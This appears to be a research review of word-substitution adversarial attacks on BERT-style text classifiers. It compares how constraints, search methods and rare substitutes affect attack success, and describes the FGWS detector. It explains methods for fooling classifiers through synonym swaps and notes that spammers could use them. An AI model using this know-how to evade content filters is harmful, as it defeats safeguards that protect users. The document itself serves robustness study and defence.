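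TextFooler's results suggest that the word-similarity limit makes a large difference. TextFooler ranks words by how much the score changes when it deletes them. Yoo and colleagues used this ranking with embedding neighbours and a limit of 0.9, and flipped BERT's predictions on 33.7% of Yelp reviews. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* reports that TextFooler itself, which also uses embedding neighbours but with a limit of 0.5, flipped 93.2% of Yelp reviews against BERT. The low success rates in the embedding column may therefore be due more to the strict limit than to the use of embeddings.

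The same study removed the constraints one at a time from a strict version of TextFooler, which flipped the classifier's label on 5.3% of Yelp reviews with all of them in place. The attack flipped 5.8% without its grammar check, 22.9% without its sentence-similarity check, and 74.6% without its word-similarity check.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested the effect of constraints by adding TextFooler's minimum word similarity of 0.5 to each attack. They kept each attack's synonym source and search method. The table shows success rates against BERT.

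| Attack | AG's News, usual constraints | AG's News, limit added | Yelp, usual constraints | Yelp, limit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% | 92.23% | 33.26% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% | 93.47% | 49.53% |
| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% | 31.50% | 0.41% |
| TextFooler (already has the limit) | 84.99% | 84.99% | 90.47% | 90.47% |

On Yelp, TextFooler moves from third place to first by a wide margin, although the attack itself is unchanged. This doesn't mean its search is better, because TextFooler takes its candidates from the same embedding space that is used to measure similarity, so many of them pass. The other attacks take candidates from different sources and depend on how much those sources overlap with that space.

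TextFooler's sentence-similarity check can also let many small changes add up to a large one, because it compares each new version of a text with the previous version. When Hauser and colleagues compared each version with the original text, at nearly the same threshold, the attack's success rate dropped from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG's News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp. When they required a word similarity of at least 0.8 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.9, it fell to 7.51% and 11.09%.

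Differences in constraints have also led researchers to credit the wrong search method. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and reported that it outperformed earlier attacks, including the genetic attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which had a stricter limit on word similarity. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* tested both search methods on BERT under the same constraints, using short film reviews.

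| Constraints | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Stricter | 10.6% | 12.0% |

The genetic search was slightly better under both sets of constraints, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries. Changing the search method made a difference of 1 to 4 points, compared with 80 or more for changing the constraints. Both searches used embedding neighbours throughout, so this is the cleanest available comparison of the effects of search and constraints.

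### How much a better search can add

Those results come from short texts, and a better search method can help more on longer ones. With WordNet substitutes on Yelp, the particle swarm beat random order by 21 points in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) report an even larger gap between PWWS and LocalSearch, an attack that searches again for the most damaging change at every step. The table shows BERT's accuracy before and after each attack.

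| Dataset | No attack | PWWS | TextFooler | LocalSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.1% | 34.7% | 36.2% | 3.5% |
| AG's News | 94.7% | 71.8% | 70.1% | 50.2% |

On IMDb, PWWS has a success rate of 63% and LocalSearch has a success rate of 96%. LocalSearch could be ahead because it can revise its choices after each swap, which PWWS cannot do, although this requires more queries.

But it's unclear whether the two attacks used the same substitutes. *Less is More* lists WordNet for PWWS and HowNet for LocalSearch in its summary of attacks. For the experiment in the table, Lu and colleagues write that they used the same substitution set "for all defenders". Defenders are methods of training a more robust classifier, so the two attacks may still have used different sets.

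If each attack kept its usual synonym source, HowNet alone could account for the IMDb gap. In the Yelp benchmark, the PWWS search order succeeded on 58.2% of reviews with WordNet and 95.1% with HowNet, close to the 63% and 96% here. PWWS and TextFooler normally use different sources but left BERT with almost the same accuracy on both datasets, which is some indirect evidence that the attacks shared a source. That could be a coincidence, so the IMDb gap isn't reliable evidence for the effect of search.

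*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) compares LocalSearch with the original search methods of five attacks, across eight datasets and 26 models. LocalSearch had much higher success rates than simple heuristics but used moderately more queries. It matched or beat population-based methods such as genetic algorithms, usually with about a tenth of their queries. A weak search can therefore fail on many texts even when the available substitutes could change the classifier's output.

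### Substitutes that change the meaning

If a larger supply of substitutes includes words that aren't synonyms, some of the attack's additional successes may not be mistakes by the classifier. In one example from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, and a reader could well agree with the new label.

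The study asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning of a passage, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). It proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. A grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's altered texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. When people judged whether a computer had altered a short film review, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

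The researchers then used human ratings to choose stricter limits for TextFooler of 0.9 for word similarity and 0.98 for sentence similarity, and added a grammar check. The average rating on the three review datasets rose to 3.94–4.18. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%.

The figures of 5% to 15% are probably closer to a minimum for the share of texts that have a valid altered version that fools BERT. Hauser and colleagues point out that such strict limits also reject substitutes that people accept.

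Hauser and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate individual swaps from four attacks. For each attack, the workers saw 100 word pairs in isolation and another 100 within a short passage. They rated whether each swap preserved the meaning, from 1 to 7. The last column shows the share of swaps in context with an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree").

| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Accepted in context |
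|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS did about as well as TextFooler when workers saw only the two words, but much worse when they saw them in context. This fits the finding that most of PWWS's synonyms belong to the wrong sense of the word. TextFooler's 24% is much higher than the 4% of embedding neighbours that WordNet lists as synonyms. TextFooler's constraints remove some of the worst candidates, and readers probably also accept some words that WordNet omits.

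BAE received the lowest ratings although it had the strictest sentence-similarity limit of the four, at 0.936. A high similarity score for the whole sentence therefore doesn't guarantee that its meaning has survived. BAE also had by far the lowest success rate, so changing the meaning isn't enough to make an attack strong.

Similarity scores from language models can be unreliable too. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used language models to rewrite whole messages and to check that each new version was similar enough to the original. On the spam datasets, one of their two attacks often produced much shorter messages with only fragments of the original content, but the checker, Llama-3-70B, still gave them high scores.

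Hauser and colleagues also estimated what share of successful attacks preserve meaning in every swap. If a share p of an attack's swaps are acceptable and the swaps are independent, a text with k swaps is valid with probability p^k. For PWWS, where p = 0.13, a text with one swap has a 13% chance of being valid and a text with two has a 1.7% chance. Averaging over the actual numbers of swaps, they estimated that about 4% of texts were valid for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The paper bases its claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning on these estimates.

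The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If some texts are full of words with good synonyms, acceptable swaps would tend to occur together and more texts would be valid. In the extreme case, every text would have either only acceptable swaps or only unacceptable ones. If the texts also had equal numbers of swaps, 13% of PWWS's texts and 24% of TextFooler's would be valid, so most would still fail the test. Hauser and colleagues instead expect the estimate to be too high, because a reader who sees several changes is less likely to agree that the meaning is the same.

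### Whether readers keep the original label

Researchers who defend these attacks point out that a text can lose some of its meaning and still deserve its original label. Jin and colleagues claim that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label people assign. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* reports that people still classified its altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Workers in the PWWS study also gave most altered film reviews their original labels.

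The label is arguably what matters for a classifier. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd but not negative. A spammer might not mind odd wording, as long as the message gets through and still works. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* acknowledges that the right constraints depend on the attacker's purpose.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020), which combined automatic measures with human judgements, does not support the defenders. It found that most attacks fooled their classifiers, but often used unnatural language and failed to properly preserve the original label.

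The wording of the question may explain part of the disagreement. Two long texts that differ by a few words can seem "similar" even if those words reverse an important point. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* therefore recommends asking directly whether the changes preserve the meaning, and Hauser and colleagues recommend showing people the changed passages.

But Yin and colleagues asked the direct question and still obtained high ratings, averaging 3.96 out of 5 on SST-2 and 4.11 on Yelp. These averages combine 50 texts each from TextFooler, BAE and an attack that misspells words. Even if every misspelled text had received a 5, TextFooler and BAE would still average about 3.4 on SST-2 and 3.7 on Yelp. TextFooler alone averaged 3.05 on Yelp in the earlier study. Ratings of meaning can therefore differ considerably between studies that ask nearly the same question.

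Yin and colleagues also asked workers to label altered texts as positive or negative, which tests directly whether the sentiment has changed. Their detector flags texts on which the classifier's predictions are unstable, and they report the results separately for texts it caught and texts it missed. The last column below combines the two groups, weighted by the share of attacked texts the detector caught and missed in the main experiments. This assumes that the relabelled texts were typical.

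| Dataset and attack | Changed sentiment, caught texts | Changed sentiment, missed texts | Share of attacked texts caught | Changed sentiment, estimated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 12.9% | 36.0% | 67.1% | 20% |
| SST-2, BAE | 13.6% | 59.7% | 45.9% | 39% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 21.1% | 41.1% | 78.7% | 25% |
| Yelp, BAE | 22.9% | 42.5% | 72.5% | 28% |

One text the detector missed shows why the two groups differ. BAE changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen" in a sentence about new films, and the classifier changed its answer from positive to negative. The new sentence is negative, so the classifier was right and there was no mistake for the detector to find. Some of the detector's apparent failures are therefore cases where the attack failed to preserve the text's meaning.

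By this estimate, 61% to 80% of the altered texts kept their original sentiment. That is far above the 1% to 4% that Hauser and colleagues considered valid, because a text can keep its sentiment even when several of its words change meaning.

TextFooler's success rate on Yelp depends heavily on the test. Under its own constraints, the attack changed the classifier's label on 93.2% of the reviews. If a quarter of those are excluded because readers would also change the label, the success rate falls to about 70%. Under the strict similarity limits, it falls to 5.3%.

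## Whether rare substitutes explain success

A larger supply of synonyms also gives an attack more rare words to choose from, which the classifier seldom or never saw in training. HowNet's advantage over WordNet could therefore come partly from these words. If rarity explained the differences between attacks, substitutes would be rarer than the words they replace, and the strongest attacks would use the rarest substitutes. Researchers have counted the words in attacked texts and consistently confirmed only the first prediction.

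### Word counts in attacked texts

Mozes and colleagues attacked RoBERTa on 2,000 IMDb reviews and on the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2. They counted how often each replaced word and each substitute occurs in the classifier's training set, then took the natural logarithm of each count. Besides PWWS and the genetic attack, they used two simple baselines. The random attack replaces randomly chosen words with random WordNet synonyms. The prioritised attack also chooses words at random, but tests each word's synonyms on the classifier and picks the most damaging one.

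The effect size below is Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by the typical spread of the data. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. Before the attacks, RoBERTa's accuracy was 93.4% on IMDb and 94.9% on SST-2.

| Dataset and attack | Replaced words, mean log frequency | Substitutes, mean log frequency | Effect size | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 87.3% |
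| IMDb, prioritised | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 41.5% |
| IMDb, genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 47.7% |
| IMDb, PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 41.0% |
| SST-2, random | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 87.2% |
| SST-2, prioritised | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 68.9% |
| SST-2, genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 40.8% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 57.4% |

On IMDb, the typical word that PWWS replaces occurs about 990 times (log frequency 6.9) and the typical substitute about 80 times (4.4), so the substitute is roughly 12 times rarer. For the random attack, the typical count falls from about 2,000 to 30, which makes the substitute about 67 times rarer.

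Some substitutes never occur in the training set. Leaving them out raises the PWWS mean on IMDb from 4.4 to 5.0 and lowers the effect size only slightly, to 0.9. On SST-2, the effect size for PWWS drops from 0.9 to 0.4, which means that much of the gap there comes from unseen words.

The two groups of words certainly differ in frequency. In every comparison, the data are more than 10^55 times as probable if there is a difference as if there is none. But this ratio grows with the number of words counted, and it doesn't show whether rarity causes the classifier's mistakes.

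### The weakest attack lowers frequency most

Mozes and colleagues used these counts to build their detector, FGWS, not to explain why attacks differ in strength. But their table is evidence against the idea that rarer substitutes make an attack stronger. On both datasets, the random attack lowers word frequency most and reduces accuracy least. PWWS lowers word frequency least, yet it leaves RoBERTa with the lowest accuracy on IMDb and the second lowest on SST-2.

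The two baselines, the random attack and the prioritised attack, give the fairest comparison because both take synonyms from WordNet, choose positions at random and may replace at most 20% of the words. Their substitutes on IMDb are almost equally rare, with typical counts of 30 and 37. Yet RoBERTa's accuracy is 87.3% under the random attack and 41.5% under the prioritised attack. The difference must come from the prioritised attack's testing of synonyms on the classifier, and for RoBERTa the damaging synonyms are no rarer than the rest.

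The other comparisons are harder to interpret because the attacks ran under different limits. PWWS had no 20% limit, because it replaces few words anyway. On SST-2, the genetic attack performed poorly under its original limit on word similarity, so Mozes and colleagues loosened that limit. The attack's low figure of 40.8% is therefore partly due to a larger supply of substitutes.

We should expect the substitutes in almost any synonym attack to be rarer than the words they replace. Most of the words in a text are common ones. WordNet lists synonyms whether or not people use them often, and most synonyms of a common word are less common than the word itself.

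### How rarity could still matter

Rare words could help an attack even if they do little harm on average. Suppose each rare synonym shifts the classifier's margin by 0.5 logits and is equally likely to raise or lower it. Ten random swaps would shift the margin by about zero on average. An attack that tests four synonyms for each word would find one that lowers the margin 15 times out of 16, so its ten swaps would lower the margin by about 4.4 logits on average. If common synonyms shifted the margin by only 0.1, the same search would lower it by about 0.9. The random swaps and the search through rare synonyms use equally rare words, but the search succeeds because those words have large, erratic effects and it can select the harmful ones.

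Mozes and colleagues also attacked two older classifiers, a CNN and an LSTM, and the counts for these give this idea some support. The table below compares random synonyms with the most damaging ones, again at random positions. The frequencies cover only substitutes that occur in the training set. The shares of unseen words are estimates from the published means. They assume that unseen words were given a log frequency of zero, which fits the published standard deviations.

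| Dataset and classifier | Random synonyms, log frequency | Most damaging synonyms, log frequency | Random synonyms, share unseen | Most damaging synonyms, share unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, CNN | 4.4 | 3.9 | 20% | 15% |
| IMDb, LSTM | 4.4 | 3.2 | 20% | 13% |
| IMDb, RoBERTa | 4.4 | 4.4 | 23% | 18% |
| SST-2, CNN | 3.8 | 3.5 | 47% | 31% |
| SST-2, LSTM | 3.8 | 3.4 | 47% | 32% |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 4.0 | 4.0 | 48% | 48% |

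For the CNN and the LSTM, the most damaging of the known synonyms are rarer than random ones. The gap is widest for the LSTM on IMDb, where the typical count is about 25 for the most damaging synonyms and 80 for random ones. RoBERTa shows no such gap, perhaps because many of these words appeared in its much larger pretraining corpus.

But the prioritised attack uses unseen words less often than the random attack in five of the six rows, and equally often in the sixth. If unfamiliarity alone explained success, unseen words should be the most useful substitutes. The prioritised attack may use them less often because an unseen word only removes evidence for the true class, while a word that occurred a few times, mostly in texts of the other class, adds evidence for that class.

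### A strong attack with common substitutes

For four attacks on BERT, Hauser and colleagues also counted how often words occurred in the training set. The table shows the median count for each attack, along with the attack's success rate under its usual constraints.

| Attack | AG's News, replaced words | AG's News, substitutes | AG's News, success | Yelp, replaced words | Yelp, substitutes | Yelp, success |
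|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 84.99% | 4,240 | 19 | 90.47% |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 64.95% | 5,715 | 13 | 92.23% |
| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 79.43% | 4,521 | 3,398 | 93.47% |
| BAE | 617 | 4 | 14.27% | 4,601 | 44 | 31.50% |

Rare substitutes are neither necessary nor sufficient for a strong attack. BERT-Attack has the highest success rate on Yelp, although its median substitute occurs 3,398 times in the training set. BAE uses the rarest substitutes on AG's News but is by far the weakest attack there.

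Constraints probably explain much of this. Hauser and colleagues suggest that BERT-Attack, which has the loosest constraints of the four, can find common words that are more effective. The other attacks must choose words closer to the original, and may have to use ones that were rare or absent in the classifier's training data, so rarity would matter most when an attack has to stay near the original meaning. The human ratings of BERT-Attack fit this explanation. Workers accepted only 7% of its swaps in context, so many of its common substitutes probably work because they change the meaning.

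The same study calculated how frequent each word was in each class, as a share of all the words in that class, and checked whether the word was most frequent in the true class. For BERT-Attack on Yelp, 75.27% of the replaced words were most frequent in the true class, but only 35.55% of the substitutes were. Since Yelp has two classes, most of the substitutes were more typical of the wrong one. Hauser and colleagues note that it would be unsurprising if such swaps fooled a classifier that only counted words.

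The shares also fell for the other attacks, for example from 74.56% to 33.76% for PWWS on Yelp. These figures are harder to interpret because the substitutes are so rare. A word that occurs once in the training set is associated with only one class, by chance, and an unseen word has no association with any class.

### Rare combinations of words

The strongest case for frequency comes from Lu and colleagues, who counted sequences of words as well as single words. An n-gram is a sequence of n neighbouring words, so a 2-gram is a word pair. If φ(g) is the number of times an n-gram g occurs in the training set, the n-gram frequency of a text x with L words is the average over all its n-grams:

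Φₙ(x) = (φ(g₁) + φ(g₂) + … + φ(g_(L−n+1))) / (L − n + 1)

An altered text x′ shows n-gram frequency descent if Φₙ(x′) < Φₙ(x). A swap can lower the frequency of word pairs while raising that of single words. For example, one attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning" in the phrase "will be impressed by this tired retread". "Stunning" is the more common word, with 22 occurrences to 6 for "impressed". But "be impressed" occurred once in the training set and "impressed by" four times, while "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occurred.

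Lu and colleagues ran six attacks, including PWWS, TextFooler and LocalSearch, against a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on IMDb and AG's News. The table shows how word frequency changed in the texts that fooled the classifiers.

| Length of sequence | Frequency fell | Unchanged | Frequency rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 91.27% | 0.75% | 7.98% |
| Word pairs | 93.51% | 2.58% | 3.92% |
| Three words | 87.29% | 10.55% | 2.17% |
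| Four words | 72.56% | 26.24% | 1.21% |

Sequences longer than two words more often show no change in frequency because most of them never occur in the training set, either before or after the swap. Word pairs therefore show the pattern best.

These percentages describe whole texts, and the formula averages raw word counts instead of their logarithms, so very common words strongly affect the result. Suppose an attack replaces a word that occurs 1,000 times with one that occurs 80 times, and replaces three words that occur 20 times each with words that occur 200 times each. The first swap lowers the total by 920 and the other three raise it by 540, so the text shows frequency descent even though three of the four substitutes are more common than the words they replaced.

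A larger problem is that Lu and colleagues don't report how often random synonym swaps would lower a text's frequency, so we can't tell whether 91% or 93.5% is unusual. The figures from Mozes and colleagues suggest that random swaps would often lower it. If the log frequencies of replaced words and random substitutes on IMDb were independent and normally distributed, a single random swap would lower the frequency about 87% of the time. The same calculation for PWWS gives 77%. These are rough estimates, since neither assumption holds exactly, but a review with dozens of random swaps would very probably show frequency descent too.

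Lu and colleagues themselves write that, for longer sequences, most substitutions lower the frequency, so choosing by frequency becomes almost the same as choosing at random.

### Lowering frequency without an attack

A separate experiment avoids the base-rate problem because no attack selects the substitutions. Lu and colleagues made two altered versions of each IMDb test review by randomly substituting words, one with a lower n-gram frequency than the original and one with a higher frequency. They compared the probabilities that a CNN assigned to the true class. The CNN did about as well on the higher-frequency versions as on the originals, and worse on the lower-frequency ones.

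This is better evidence that frequency affects a classifier, but the two versions remove different words as well as inserting different ones. A swap that lowers frequency usually replaces a common word, and one that raises it usually replaces a rare word. The CNN may have learnt more from the common words, in which case losing them would reduce its accuracy more, whatever replaced them.

The effect of random rare synonyms also seems to vary between classifiers. In IMDb tests by Mozes and colleagues, the random attack lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 83.1% to 64.7% and the CNN's from 86.0% to 73.0%, but RoBERTa's only from 93.4% to 87.3%. Rare synonyms evidently lower accuracy to some extent even without a search, but for all three classifiers most of the prioritised attack's damage depends on choosing the right synonym.

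### Training on rarer wording

If classifiers make mistakes because some wording is rare, training them on more of that wording should reduce the mistakes. Lu and colleagues tested this with a method that replaces each word's vector during training with a weighted mixture of its synonyms' vectors. The usual version uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the weights, favouring synonyms that increase its error. Their version instead favours synonyms that make the text's single words or word pairs rarer, regardless of the effect on the classifier's error.

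They then attacked the trained classifiers with PWWS, TextFooler and LocalSearch. The table gives the accuracy under attack, averaged over the three attacks and three classifiers.

| Training | IMDb | AG's News |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.7% | 59.1% |
| Guided by gradients | 68.2% | 86.1% |
| Guided by single-word frequency | 67.8% | 84.4% |
| Guided by word-pair frequency | 69.3% | 85.5% |

Using word frequency protects the classifiers about as well as using gradients, even though the frequency method chooses synonyms without regard to the classifier's mistakes. On IMDb, the CNN was also more accurate on unaltered reviews with the version that uses word pairs (87.6%) than with the gradient version (83.8%).

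Part of the benefit may come from training on synonyms of any kind. Both versions start from random weights, so both expose the classifier to mixtures of synonyms before frequency or gradients have any influence. The table does not include a version with purely random weights. Gradient-guided training also made rare sequences more common in the training data, although it never used their frequencies.

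In a simpler experiment that did include random substitution, Lu and colleagues added altered AG's News texts to the training set and then attacked the classifiers with PWWS. Lowering the frequency of word pairs gave the best protection. Lowering the frequency of longer word sequences helped less, since it is close to choosing substitutes at random. This suggests that frequency has an effect beyond that of random substitution, at least on that dataset.

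Training on synonyms chosen without regard to frequency can also make a classifier much harder to attack. Hauser and colleagues replaced important words during BERT's training with randomly drawn embedding neighbours, favouring those less similar to the original. TextFooler's success rate fell from 84.99% to 52.37% on AG's News and from 90.47% to 29.79% on Yelp. This training gave BERT more exposure to the substitutes, but it also taught BERT to keep the same label when such words are swapped. Neither this experiment nor training guided by frequency can separate the two effects.

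Word frequency also helps defenders after training. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitutions Without Performance Sacrifice* (2021) presents a defence that randomly replaces some words before classifying a text. Considering word frequency when choosing the replacements improved accuracy on both original and attacked texts. But a defence can exploit the rarity of substitutes even if rarity isn't what made the attack work.

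### Why a rare word might mislead a classifier

As in the thriller example, a classifier has little evidence about a word that is rare in its training data. If the word occurs in only two reviews and both happen to be negative, the classifier may wrongly learn to associate it with negative reviews, with no other examples to correct the error.

Pretraining can make up for this only if the word was common enough in the pretraining data, because a rare word's vector is seldom updated. *Dict-BERT* (2021) describes the resulting vectors as poor and cites theoretical work that attributes the problem to these infrequent updates.

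Splitting rare words into subwords can make them even harder for a model to interpret. BERT has a fixed vocabulary of whole words and fragments, and splits any other word into fragments. *Rare Words* (Schick and Schütze, 2019) gives the example of "unicycle", which becomes "un", "ic", "y" and "cle". None of these suggests a cycle with one wheel, as "uni" and "cycle" might have. BERT completed "A lime is a" with "lime", "lemon" and "fruit", but completed "A kumquat is a" with "noun", "horse" and "dog".

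Schick and Schütze tested this on thousands of words, using BERT before it had been trained as a classifier. In one task, BERT had to name something of the same general kind as a given word. For words that occurred more than 256 times in a Wikipedia corpus, BERT's top 16 suggestions included an acceptable answer more than half of the time. For rarer words, the highest-ranked acceptable answer was most often between 64th and 128th.

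In *BERTRAM* (2019), Schick and Schütze examined how rare substitutes affect a classifier. They took texts that BERT classified correctly and masked the most important words, up to five per text, until BERT's prediction changed. They then replaced each masked word with a random rare synonym or, less often, a misspelling. They counted a word as rare if it occurred fewer than 100 times in a large collection of Wikipedia articles and books. They didn't test the substitutes on BERT while building the dataset, so the procedure couldn't select the most damaging ones.

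BERT's accuracy on the altered AG's News texts was 56.5% after an average of 1.82 replacements per text, and it was lower on texts with the rarest substitutes. Unlike the random attack on RoBERTa, this procedure replaces important words, where a rare substitute lowers accuracy a lot even without a search among synonyms. The result overstates the danger for ordinary texts because the dataset contains only texts whose label changes when a few words are hidden. Hiding those words would have reduced accuracy to zero, so the rare substitutes still gave BERT enough information to classify more than half of the texts correctly.

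Schick and Schütze then gave BERT an additional vector for each rare word. A separate model had built each vector from the word's spelling and from sentences containing it. Nothing else changed, so any improvement must come from the better representation of rare words. The table covers texts with at least one WordNet synonym. MNLI contains sentence pairs, and DBPedia contains short descriptions in 14 categories.

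| Dataset | BERT alone | With additional vectors | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 61.9% | 65.3% | 9% |
| MNLI | 53.4% | 58.6% | 11% |
| DBPedia | 57.6% | 67.2% | 23% |

Poor representations of rare words therefore cause some of the errors. The others may come from vectors that are still not good enough, or from "synonyms" that don't fit the sentence. Rarity here refers to general text, whereas the counts from attacked texts come from the classifier's own training set. BERT may have learned a word in pretraining even if the word is absent from a set of film reviews.

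### Separating frequency from supply

The most direct test is to forbid rare substitutes and see whether attacks still work. Mozes and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, allowing a substitute only if it was as frequent as the original word. The attacks became substantially weaker, but Mozes and colleagues attribute this to the restriction leaving fewer candidate substitutes. They give no success rates for the restricted attacks.

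A control attack could separate the effect of using rare substitutes from the effect of having more substitutes to choose from. If a word has twelve synonyms and only three are as frequent as the word itself, the restricted attack can use those three, and the control attack can use three drawn at random from all twelve. A word that loses all its synonyms under the restriction must lose them in the control as well. Both attacks would then have the same number of candidates for every word, but most of the control's candidates would be rare.

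Suppose the unrestricted attack succeeds on 60% of the texts and the restricted attack on 25%. If the control attack also succeeds on about 25%, having fewer candidates explains the whole drop. If it succeeds on 50%, having fewer candidates explains 10 points of the drop, and removing rare words explains the other 25. But equally frequent synonyms might differ from rare ones in how closely they match the original meaning, so the control attack's candidates would also have to match it about as closely as the restricted attack's do.

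## FGWS, a detector that replaces only rare words

Substitutes are usually rarer than the words they replace, whether or not their rarity is what fools the classifier. FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions), the detector from Mozes and colleagues, relies on this difference. It replaces the rare words in a text with more common words of similar meaning, and flags the text as attacked if the classifier then becomes much less confident in its answer.

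### The algorithm step by step

FGWS needs a list of how often each word occurs in the classifier's training set. It also needs a frequency threshold, δ, and a limit on how far a probability may fall, γ. With φ(x) as the natural logarithm of the count for word x, it processes a text X as follows:

1. Mark every word with φ(x) < δ.
2. For each marked word, collect its WordNet synonyms and its K nearest neighbours among the GloVe word vectors. K is the average number of WordNet synonyms per word, which was 6 for IMDb and 8 for SST-2.
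3. Take the most frequent of these candidates. If it is more frequent than the marked word, put it in that word's place. Otherwise, leave the word as it is.
4. Run the classifier on the original text X and the new text X′. If y is the class it predicted for X, flag the text when P(y | X) − P(y | X′) > γ.

FGWS makes all its replacements at once, without testing any of them on the classifier, so it needs only two queries per text. PWWS can need more than a thousand to attack a long review.

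In the earlier example, "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and RoBERTa classified the result as negative with 56.3% probability. FGWS changed both words back, which restored the original sentence and its 99.9% positive score. The probability of the negative class fell by about 56 percentage points, so FGWS flags the text if the threshold γ is below 0.56.

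FGWS can recover the exact original words because WordNet's synonyms work in both directions. If "impertinent" is a synonym of "smart", then "smart" is a synonym of "impertinent", and FGWS will replace "impertinent" with "smart" unless another candidate is more frequent.

FGWS can also succeed without recovering the original word. The genetic attack changed "first good then bothersome" to "first good then galling", and RoBERTa's prediction went from 74.5% negative to 88.7% positive. FGWS replaced "galling" with "annoying", and the prediction returned to negative, at 91.3%.

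### How δ and γ are set

Mozes and colleagues chose both thresholds, δ and γ, using validation texts, 1,000 reviews for IMDb and 872 sentences for SST-2. They ran the prioritised attack, the stronger of their two baselines, on these texts. They then tried eleven values of δ, from the lowest to the highest word frequency in steps of ten percentiles, and kept the one that gave the best detection. They set γ so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of the unaltered validation texts.

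The thresholds affect each other. Raising δ lets FGWS undo more of an attack's substitutions, but it also changes more words in unaltered texts, which makes the classifier's confidence fall more often. To stay within the 10% limit, γ must then rise, so FGWS flags an attacked text only if the confidence falls further.

The limit allows detectors to be compared at similar false positive rates. It applies to the validation texts, so the rate on the test texts differed slightly, at 9.3% on IMDb and 11.4% on SST-2. The limit also caps F1. With equal numbers of attacked and unaltered texts, a detector that caught every attack and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered texts would have an F1 of 95.2%.

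A 10% false positive rate would be a serious problem where attacks are uncommon. Suppose an attacker has used PWWS on 100 of 10,000 film reviews. FGWS catches 76.4% of such texts, or about 76, but with a false positive rate of 9.3% it also flags about 921 of the 9,900 unaltered reviews, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be false. Mozes and colleagues also tried limiting false positives to 1% and 5%. FGWS still caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of the attacked texts on IMDb and between 31.7% and 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the attack and the limit.

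### Why FGWS leaves common words alone

FGWS leaves common words in place because attacks tend to insert rare ones. A classifier has also usually learnt more from common words, so replacing them could change its output on unaltered texts and cause those texts to be flagged by mistake.

When Mozes and colleagues applied FGWS to unaltered test texts, accuracy hardly changed on IMDb. The change was 0.0 percentage points for the CNN, +1.0 for the LSTM and −0.2 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, accuracy fell by 1.8, 2.9 and 1.8 points respectively. SST-2 sentences are short, so they have fewer other words to offset a bad replacement. The paper gives no accuracies for a version that also replaces common words, so we can't tell how much of this stability comes from replacing only rare ones.

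Overall accuracy also does not reflect changes to individual texts. FGWS chooses the most frequent candidate rather than the closest in meaning, and it ignores context. In one favourable IMDb review, it changed "wholeheartedly recommend" to "disagree recommend" and replaced several other words. RoBERTa's prediction changed from 99.4% positive to 50.1% negative, so FGWS wrongly flagged the review as an attack. In an SST-2 sentence, it changed the name of the skateboarder Tony Hawk to "kevin pitch" and "jersey shore techno" to "new sea music", which also reversed the predicted label. Names are often rare in the training set, but they have no synonyms in the usual sense, and their nearest neighbours are other names.

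### What FGWS misses

FGWS ignores any substitute whose frequency is at or above δ. In one IMDb review, PWWS changed "check it out" to "stop it out", and FGWS left "stop" in place. "Stop" occurs about 690 times in the training set, compared with about 490 for "check". FGWS still detected the attack because it changed "undecomposed fun" back to "good fun" and made several other replacements, which together moved RoBERTa's prediction from 60.1% negative to 88.9% positive. If an attack used only common substitutes, FGWS would have nothing to undo. BERT-Attack comes close to this on Yelp, where its median substitute occurs 3,398 times.

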